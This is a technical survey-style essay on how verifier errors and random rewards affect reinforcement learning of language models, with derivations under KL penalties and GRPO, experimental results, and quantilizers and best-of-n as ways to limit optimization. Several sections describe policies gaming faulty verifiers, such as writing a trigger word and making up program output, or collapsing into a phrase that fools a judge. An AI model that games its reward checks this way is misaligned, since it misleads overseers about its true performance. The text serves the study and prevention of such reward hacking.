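Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass the tests 60% of the time, and a trick that fools the tests passes 90% of the time. If the verifier flips 20% of its verdicts at random, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.56 and the trick earns 0.74. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, but the trick still earns more.

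A smaller gap does matter if there is a KL penalty. Putting the noisy reward into the formula for the best penalized policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{e+(1-2e)\,r}{\beta}\right) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/(1-2e)}\right).$$

The constant *e* drops out because it is the same for every response. The best policy is therefore the one for the clean reward with a penalty of β/(1 − 2*e*), which is 1.67 times the original penalty when 20% of verdicts are flipped. If β is 0.1 and the trick and the honest attempt are equally likely under the reference policy, the best policy produces the trick 20 times as often as the honest attempt without flips and 6 times as often with them. Raising β to 0.167 without flipping any verdicts also gives a ratio of 6 to 1.

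So random flips can reduce gaming, but only by weakening everything the policy learns. Unlike a larger β, they also add variance. In the example, distinguishing the trick from honest work at a given confidence level takes about 3.7 times as many samples when the verdicts are noisy.

Real verifiers rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, give the general formula. With a false positive rate ρ⁺ and a false negative rate ρ⁻, the expected reward is

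$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r.$$

The multiplier is Youden's *J*, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For even flips it equals 1 − 2*e*.

### The effect under GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the effect of scaling every reward down by the same factor. It doesn't cancel the effect of random flips, because they shrink the average gap between right and wrong answers proportionally more than they shrink the standard deviation.

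If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, clean rewards have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). With flips, the chance of a reward is *F* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, and the standard deviation becomes √(*F*(1 − *F*)). The flips therefore act like multiplying β by

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

With 20% flips, this is still 1.67 when the policy solves the problem half the time, but it rises to 2.4 at a solve rate of 10% or 90% and to 6.8 at 1% or 99%. Noise weakens learning most on problems the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

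El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a lower success rate when the rewards are noisy, though still above the reference policy's. The size of the drop depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. For a problem the model solves 20% of the time before training, their formula with β = 1 gives a final success rate of 68% when the rewards are clean and 45% when 20% of them are flipped. With β = 0.25, the rates are nearly 100% and 99%.

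They also propose a correction that estimates the two error rates and rescales the training signal to undo the errors' average effect. It raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 percentage points with existing reward models as verifiers. A designer who added the flips on purpose would gain nothing from this correction, because it would also restore the trick's full advantage.

### Learning, drift and collapse

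Without a KL penalty, theory predicts that random errors change the speed of learning and not where it ends. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a policy as a set of competing ways to answer a prompt, some right and some wrong. In the simplest case there is one of each, and *b* is the probability of the wrong one. Under GRPO it changes at the rate

$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

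where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The fraction *J*/σ is the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers. Everything else on the right-hand side is positive apart from the minus sign, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy only drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers take over.

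Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems for two passes. They flipped unit test results at chosen rates, used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
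| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order is what the theory predicts, and the collapse at a *J* of only −0.1 is striking. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ because σ differs. When a model is right 13% of the time, a verifier that misses 70% of right answers rewards 4% of responses, so σ is 0.19. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards 74% of responses, so σ is 0.44. Under the formula, early learning is therefore about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. The order reverses late in training, when nearly every answer is right, because few wrong answers remain to be accepted but false negatives keep adding noise. To halve its remaining errors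 then, a policy must increase its total training by a factor of about 1.4 if there are no false negatives, and by a factor of 2 if there are some.

### Flipping one verdict or a whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others with accurate tests. In the main experiments, each time a prompt came up, they decided at random whether to invert the test results for all 16 responses to it.

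The model's average share of tests passed late in training was 0.890 with clean rewards, 0.884 with either 10% or 20% noise, and 0.870 with 30%. It fell to 0.806 at 40% and to 0.355 at 50%, where results varied enormously between runs. The claims in the latest version of the paper are more cautious than its title. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and Plesner and colleagues say that their results establish no general tolerance threshold.

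Inverting a whole group is also unusually mild noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at 20% noise the average advantage is exactly 0.6 times the clean one. Flipping 10% of results separately for each response or each test lowered the best scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, while inverting whole groups lowered them by less than 1 point. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

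Ties may explain part of the difference. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, clean rewards are tied and give no training signal, and inverting every verdict in the group leaves them tied. Flipping each verdict independently with probability 10% breaks the tie 81% of the time. If only one verdict flips, that correct response gets an advantage of −3.9, and training pushes the policy away from it.

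Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice that a verifier should above all avoid false positives. The paper's latest version no longer supports that advice. In its test of unequal error rates, swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a small effect of formatting penalties, so the test couldn't have shown which kind of error does more harm.

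### Where random errors cost accuracy

Other experiments found drops in performance ranging from slight to severe. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. A 10% rate of random false negatives lowered this to 47.8%, and the same rate of false positives lowered it to 46.8%.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes results with larger losses. In one set of experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. The flips tested by El Mansouri and colleagues lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

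Much of this disagreement comes from the training set-up. The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a penalty. With that penalty, the final policy depends on *J*, so longer training may not close the gap. They also turned off clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. These differences don't explain the Llama collapse, which suggests that some models tolerate noise much less than *J* alone would imply.

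Wrong answer keys differ from random verifier mistakes, even if the error rate looks the same, because they don't average out over training. In this they are like fixed labeling mistakes in a preference dataset. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

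### False positives that a policy can trigger

Many real verifiers look good enough by the standard of *J*. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on the same mathematics benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.50. If those errors were random, both verifiers would train a policy in the right direction.

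Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested verifiers that make systematic mistakes. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so an exact verifier was available. They then introduced specific faults into it. One version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a close relative of GRPO. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy.

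| Verifier used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
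| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors had little effect on Qwen. They hurt OLMo more, so 500 steps weren't always enough for it to recover from the delay. The systematic false negative did almost no harm, because the models learned to avoid the format it rejected. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

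The systematic false positives did far more damage. A random false positive rate stays the same as the policy changes, but when a particular word triggers the error, the policy can learn to write that word, which raises the rate. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. *J* was then close to zero, and almost every response earned a reward, so the policy had little left to learn from.

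### Why the overall error rate is a poor guide

The "Certainly" and "python" faults had such different effects because of what else the models wrote. In Egashira and colleagues' example, the model trained with the "Certainly" fault opens with that word and works through the sum correctly. The model trained with the "python" fault writes a short program, makes up the program's output and gives that as the answer.

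The *conditional advantage* of a trigger measures this difference. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under the exact verifier. Suppose 20% of all responses are right, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. If responses with the trigger are right 40% of the time, its conditional advantage is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.4 = +0.5. If they are right 5% of the time, it is about −0.4.

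To see how this affects training, the researchers used many three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Four of them show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
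| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

If a phrase that triggers false rewards tends to appear in correct answers, it spreads with them, and the true reward levels off too early. A rare phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers disappears as the policy learns to solve the problems, before the policy can exploit it. If such a phrase is common, the policy learns to exploit the false rewards instead. The model rewarded for "reason step by", a phrase from its own instructions, ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering.

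The first and last phrases were about equally common at the start, so the verifier's initial error rates were probably similar, yet one run ended at 0.68 and the other at 0.02. A 50% rate of random false positives did less harm than either. A lower error rate can even do more harm. When the researchers halved the range of approximate answers the verifier accepted, by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer, final accuracy fell further, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the verifier now encouraged consistent over- or underestimates.

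A model also has to write the trigger occasionally before training can reinforce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault did not harm it.

These faults are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar outcomes with real verifiers. One language-model judge was easily swayed by the opening words of a solution, and 94% of the outputs from a policy trained against it became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. By contrast, false positives from weak unit tests in one set of Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The policy apparently found no way to exploit these errors, which behaved much like random noise.

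The survey of 58 studies concludes that the structure of the errors determines whether a policy learns, stalls or collapses, while their rate determines how much harm the errors do within each outcome. However, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the evidence covers little variety in models.

### A loophole that works half the time

An appendix to Egashira and colleagues' paper reports the closest thing to a test of whether deliberate randomness reduces gaming. The researchers changed the "python" fault so that a wrong answer containing the word earned a reward only 80% or 50% of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run started to collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps and reached a middling score. At 50%, neither model exploited the fault, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact verifier.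 The milder faults also did less damage when they occurred less often.

This success doesn't carry over to random flips in general, because the randomness applied only to the loophole. If the fault always fires, a right and a wrong answer that both contain "python" each earn 1, so the policy has no reason to get the sum right. If it fires half the time, the right answer still earns 1 and the wrong one averages 0.5. Flipping 20% of all verdicts instead would give both answers an average of 0.8, so the policy would still have no reason to prefer the right one.

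The restored gap between right and wrong answers explains the result at 50% better than Gupta and Joshi's explanation, which is that the conditional advantage was too low. Theirs can't be right, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward, and changing how often the fault fires doesn't affect it. Another experiment in the paper, which alternated between the faulty verifier and the exact one, supports the gap explanation. Using the exact verifier on every second step, which makes the loophole work about half the time, prevented the "python" collapse. Using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse.

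A designer who could identify the loophole would close it, but randomness might still help someone who has several imperfect verifiers and doesn't know their faults. If two verifiers have different loopholes and the code picks one at random for each response, a trick that works on only one of them passes half the time, while a right answer that both accept always passes. Requiring every response to pass both verifiers would cut the trick's reward to zero, so, as with a long rubric, choosing at random makes sense mainly when checking everything is too expensive. The verifiers also have to fail in different ways. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

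### Information that noise cannot add

When a model exploits a verifier's false positives, the problem is hard to notice because the reward keeps rising. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of responses early in training and 60% later, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%. True accuracy has fallen from 45% to 42%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) that no one can tell from the training record whether the verifier accepted wrong responses. The record contains prompts, responses and verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted response were right. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer right answers. The proof covers penalties that keep the policy near its starting point. It also covers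 random flips of the recorded verdicts, since these contain no information about which accepted answers are wrong.

Random flips weaken reliable and unreliable rewards alike, so some methods try to estimate which rewards are unreliable and give those less weight. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the final layer of a learned reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. They give less weight to responses where a small change would be enough. This beat the alternatives in most of their tests. But a reward model can also be wrong with high confidence, and this method would leave such errors at nearly full weight.

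Moya and colleagues instead add outside information by checking whether some of the accepted responses are correct. They use these checks to push the policy away from wrong answers that the verifier accepted and toward correct ones. In their language-model experiment, ordinary training raised the verifier's reward while true accuracy fell, and adding the checks reversed the decline.

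## Random rewards that raised a mathematics score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards assigned by coin toss. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because they have a *J* of zero, so a policy trained on them should drift without improving.

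The random rewards did worse than the correct ones, so this result doesn't show that noise helps. Random rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so the gain must have come from abilities or memories the model already had. Researchers disagree about which ones, and about how training on noise brought them out.

### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues used GRPO with no KL penalty and 16 responses to each problem. The model scored 49.4% before training, and they trained it for 300 steps under each of five rewards.

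| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Only the coin-toss reward ignores the response completely. The reward for wrong answers still carries some information, because many wrong answers are close to the right one, and the model has to finish its solution to match them.

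Setting the chance of a random reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 responses contains a reward. In the other groups, all responses score the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

The effect mostly did not appear in other models. Shao and colleagues tested ten, and with random rewards the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models' scores stayed about the same or fell. The effect was also weaker on newer questions. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, the four rewards other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

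### More answers written as code

Before training, 65.0% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 59.5%, about half of the gain. Other habits probably contributed too. For example, Shao and colleagues found that training easily reduces repetition, and less repetition also tends to go with better scores.

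A prompt can produce much of the same improvement. When the researchers made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. One version of OLMo 2 already wrote code in 98% of its responses, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Amplifying its use of code would therefore not have helped.

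### How clipping could favor likely responses

Random rewards give every response an average advantage of zero. This is true even if most of the model's responses are right, because most of the penalized responses are then right as well. Without some asymmetry in the algorithm, the updates should cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping supplies the asymmetry. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping limits how far those updates move the policy. For each token (a word or part of a word), let *R* be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. With the usual limit of ε = 0.2, a positive advantage stops having any effect once *R* exceeds 1.2, but a negative one can still push the probability down. Below 0.8 the reverse is true. Averaged over random rewards, the gradient is

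$$
\begin{cases}
+\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R < 1-\varepsilon,\\
0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le R \le 1+\varepsilon,\\
-\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R > 1+\varepsilon,
\end{cases}
$$

where μ is a positive constant. Tokens that leave the permitted range get pushed back toward it.

A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so it never gets pushed down. It does get pushed back up if it falls below 68%. A token with a probability of 2% gets pushed down as soon as it rises above 2.4%. Over many updates, likely choices tend to become more likely, and it is hard for unlikely ones to gain probability. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the likely choices include writing code.

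To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. Random rewards raised both the average token probability and the share of code when clipping was on, but produced no reliable improvement when it was off. However, two of the three methods made only one update per batch, an eighth as many as with clipping, which could also explain why scores in those runs barely moved. The third method deleted the clipping rule, and its results varied greatly between runs, with some reaching high scores. Clipping may therefore make the gain more reliable without being necessary for it.

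Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provide separate evidence that the effect of random rewards depends on the training algorithm. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO drifted toward the options that were more likely at the start, and a basic policy-gradient method did not. This supports the idea that GRPO favors behavior that is already likely, though it doesn't show that clipping is the cause.

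### What the rival explanations predict

Two other explanations are that Qwen had memorized the test and that random rewards can help any sufficiently strong model. These explanations predict the gain under different conditions.

| Explanation | Without clipping | On fresh problems | In other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping amplifies likely behavior | Gain disappears | Gain can remain | Gain if the model's usual method works well |
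| The model memorized the test | Gain can remain | Gain disappears | Gain if the model has seen the test |
| The model is already strong | Gain remains | Gain remains if the model does well on them | Gain in strong models of any family |

#### Memorized problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

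Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the MATH-500 result.

The experiment does not fully support the second conclusion. A model can be strong at competition problems but weak at ten-step arithmetic with long decimals, so the strength explanation could also predict no gain. The clipping explanation predicts no gain either, because the model typically gave its tokens a probability of only about 50% on the ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how training brings out memorized answers, so the clipping and memorization explanations are compatible. Clipping would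 amplify whatever outputs are already likely, which on MATH-500 would include memorized solutions.

Memory also can't be the whole story, since Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in familiar problems.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the network. When they copied internal activations from a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards into the untrained one, it recovered many of the right answers. The same procedure recovered very few in Llama. They could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by scaling particular neurons in the middle layers. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any question it got right only because it had learned to present its answer properly.

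The prompt format seems to matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and that training mostly restored the score it already got without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

#### Model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

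Despite that ratio, a bias from clipping could still matter, because it would accumulate over many updates while the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards. Over 300 updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 294 because they partly cancel, while a steady push of size 1 adds up to 300. The training runs are better evidence. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. The policy also became less concentrated on its likely responses in the unclipped runs, so the gain doesn't seem to require greater concentration.

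Chen and colleagues think the model's starting accuracy matters more. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before unclipped training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. They report that the Llama version's base and teacher models both showed contamination on MATH-500, so memorization could explain its improvement. The smaller Qwen model may be contaminated too, which suggests contamination isn't enough to produce a gain.

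Their theory measures how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If *n* of *G* responses are right, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 responses, the loss of signal is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are right. The formula helps explain why strong models train more smoothly on noise, but it doesn't explain why their scores rise, because random rewards don't favor right answers on average.

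#### Gains on fresh problems

The newest evidence fits poorly with all three explanations. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development, using newly generated arithmetic problems. One copy started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gain because the problems were new, and a model that starts at 13.5% is not strong.

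The average gain depended heavily on chance. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and those four account for the gain. Across 12 copies from the same stage of development, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above +10 points in only three.

Mao and colleagues also trained two neighboring copies on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The quality of the responses can't explain this difference because both copies were trained on the same ones.

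In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model saw no real problems in training, so it probably learned to respond more usefully to the instruction. They allow that it may only have become more reliable at giving answers it could already produce. Picking the best run requires an answer key, so a designer who had only random rewards couldn't count on getting 68.5%.

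The choice of training prompts also matters when the questions are real. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) find that random rewards can improve performance when training uses only mathematics problems, but degrade the model when it uses a broad mix of prompts.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A mixture of causes best fits the evidence. Random updates can push a model toward a habit or format it already has, clipping may make this more likely, and contamination makes the result look especially good on MATH-500. It is unclear how much each contributes and why neighboring copies of one model respond so differently.

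### Controls for claims that noise helps

Shao and colleagues now say that the random rewards behind Qwen's large gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Anyone who claims that a coarse or noisy reward works well therefore needs to show that the reward itself caused the improvement.

The most useful control is a run with random rewards on the same model and prompts. Suppose a designer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a very noisy verifier and its MATH-500 score rises by 24 points. Random rewards raise the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards by 29.1, so the verifier's information added only 2.6 of a possible 7.7 points, or 34%. Without the control, the verifier would seem to provide 82% of the benefit of correct rewards. The control needs several runs because results could vary widely from one run to another.

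Some of the experiments with random verifier errors include this control. When Rad and colleagues set *J* to zero, their model barely improved, so the larger gains at lower error rates came from the verifier's verdicts.

Testing a second model family guards against a habit specific to the first, such as Qwen's use of code, and using a benchmark newer than the model guards against memorized answers. Neither check can replace the random-reward run. Clay and colleagues chose OLMo 3 as a model whose scores don't rise artificially under random rewards, but Mao and colleagues used random rewards to get large gains on fresh arithmetic problems with some of its earlier copies.

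A claim that imprecise rewards reduce gaming needs the same comparison with a random reward. No policy can game a random reward, because nothing the policy does affects it, so a random reward would do best on a test that only counted exploits. The imprecise reward also has to beat the random one on the true objective.

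## Agents that limit how hard they optimize

Random flips in a verifier act like a larger KL penalty, but they also add variance. A designer who wants weaker optimization therefore does better to keep the reward exact and limit how hard the agent optimizes it. One simple way is *satisficing*, or accepting any action that scores above some threshold. But this rule doesn't specify which acceptable action to take, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring one is still a satisficer.

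Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer first chooses a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the agent's place, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer then ranks the actions by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution.

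### The bound on hidden costs

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer gives actions below the cutoff zero probability and multiplies the probabilities of those above it by 1/*q* so that they add up to 1. No action's probability rises by more than this factor, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy reward leaves out. If *c* is never negative, then

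$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. Suppose one action has a base probability of 0.001 and does 100 units of harm, and no other action does any. The expected harm is 0.1 units under the base distribution and at most 1 unit under a 10% quantilizer. A maximizer always takes the harmful action if it has the highest score, which does 100 units of harm.

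The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely do much harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other rule gives a better guarantee from this information. In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from the action whose probability the rule has increased by the largest factor. Among rules that limit this factor to 1/*q*, a quantilizer earns the most proxy reward, because it applies the full factor to the top actions and drops the rest.

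### A pass mark with the ties already settled

A quantilizer considers only whether an action's score falls in the top fraction. It treats the proxy reward as having two grades and breaks ties by sampling from the base distribution, so quantilizing is another way to coarsen the reward. The tie-breaking matters as much as the grades. If the harmful action passes, an agent that simply maximizes a pass-or-fail reward may take it every time, while a 10% quantilizer takes it at most 1% of the time.

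A KL penalty can break ties between equally rewarded responses. Suppose a response earns 1 if it is in the reference policy's top 10% and 0 otherwise, and the penalty's weight β is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of passing responses by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Passing responses make up 99.96% of its output and keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, so the best policy is almost exactly a 10% quantilizer.

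If a reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, keeping only the answers that a right-or-wrong verifier accepts can raise the expected hidden harm to at most 10 times the reference model's. If the model solves the problem only once in 1,000 attempts, that limit rises to about 1,000 times.

In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one contributor calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Using the pass mark with a KL penalty may be one way to do it, but the designer would have to estimate the cutoff for the top 10% separately for each prompt, and training may stop well short of the best policy.

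### Best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* responses, is easier than quantilizing. A response must be among the *n* to be selected, so its chance of selection is at most *n* times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound on hidden harm as a 10% quantilizer. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-*n* simpler and almost as good. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and a 1% quantilizer averages 2.67.

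In the selection example, noise also lowers the quality of the chosen response. Suppose the quality of responses has a variance of 1, and the scorer adds independent normal noise with the same variance. The top-scoring response of 100 then has an average score of 3.55 but an average true quality of only 1.77, compared with 2.51 when scores are exact. Half the variation in scores is noise, so on average half of the winner's lead comes from noise. The designer would need about 3,000 noisily scored candidates to match the quality of the best of 100 exactly scored ones.

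With exact scores, 16 candidates are enough to reach a quality of 1.77, and this is also safer. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and scores so far above the rest that the noise hardly matters. A harmful response is then selected 9.5% of the time with 100 noisy candidates and 1.6% of the time with 16 exact ones. A designer who wants less optimization should reduce the number of candidates, *n*, instead of adding noise to the scores.

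### When more selection makes things worse

Normally distributed noise makes selection inefficient, but adding candidates still improves the average quality of the winner. With rare large errors, adding candidates can lower it. Suppose the scores are exact except that one response in 1,000, regardless of quality, gets an extra 10 points. The average true quality of the winner is 1.52 for best-of-10, 2.27 for best-of-100 and 1.37 for best-of-1,000. It drops at 1,000 because the winner is then usually a response that got the extra points.

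Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a rise and fall in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges and supplied the "gold" reward. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed

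$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and the method. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows so slowly that overshooting the best *n* does little harm at first. If the gold reward peaked at best-of-100, best-of-1,000 would keep 92% of the gain, and the gain would not disappear until *n* reached about 5 million. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so it can move much further from the initial policy. It also needs more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

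Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold rewards. A KL penalty, however, had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

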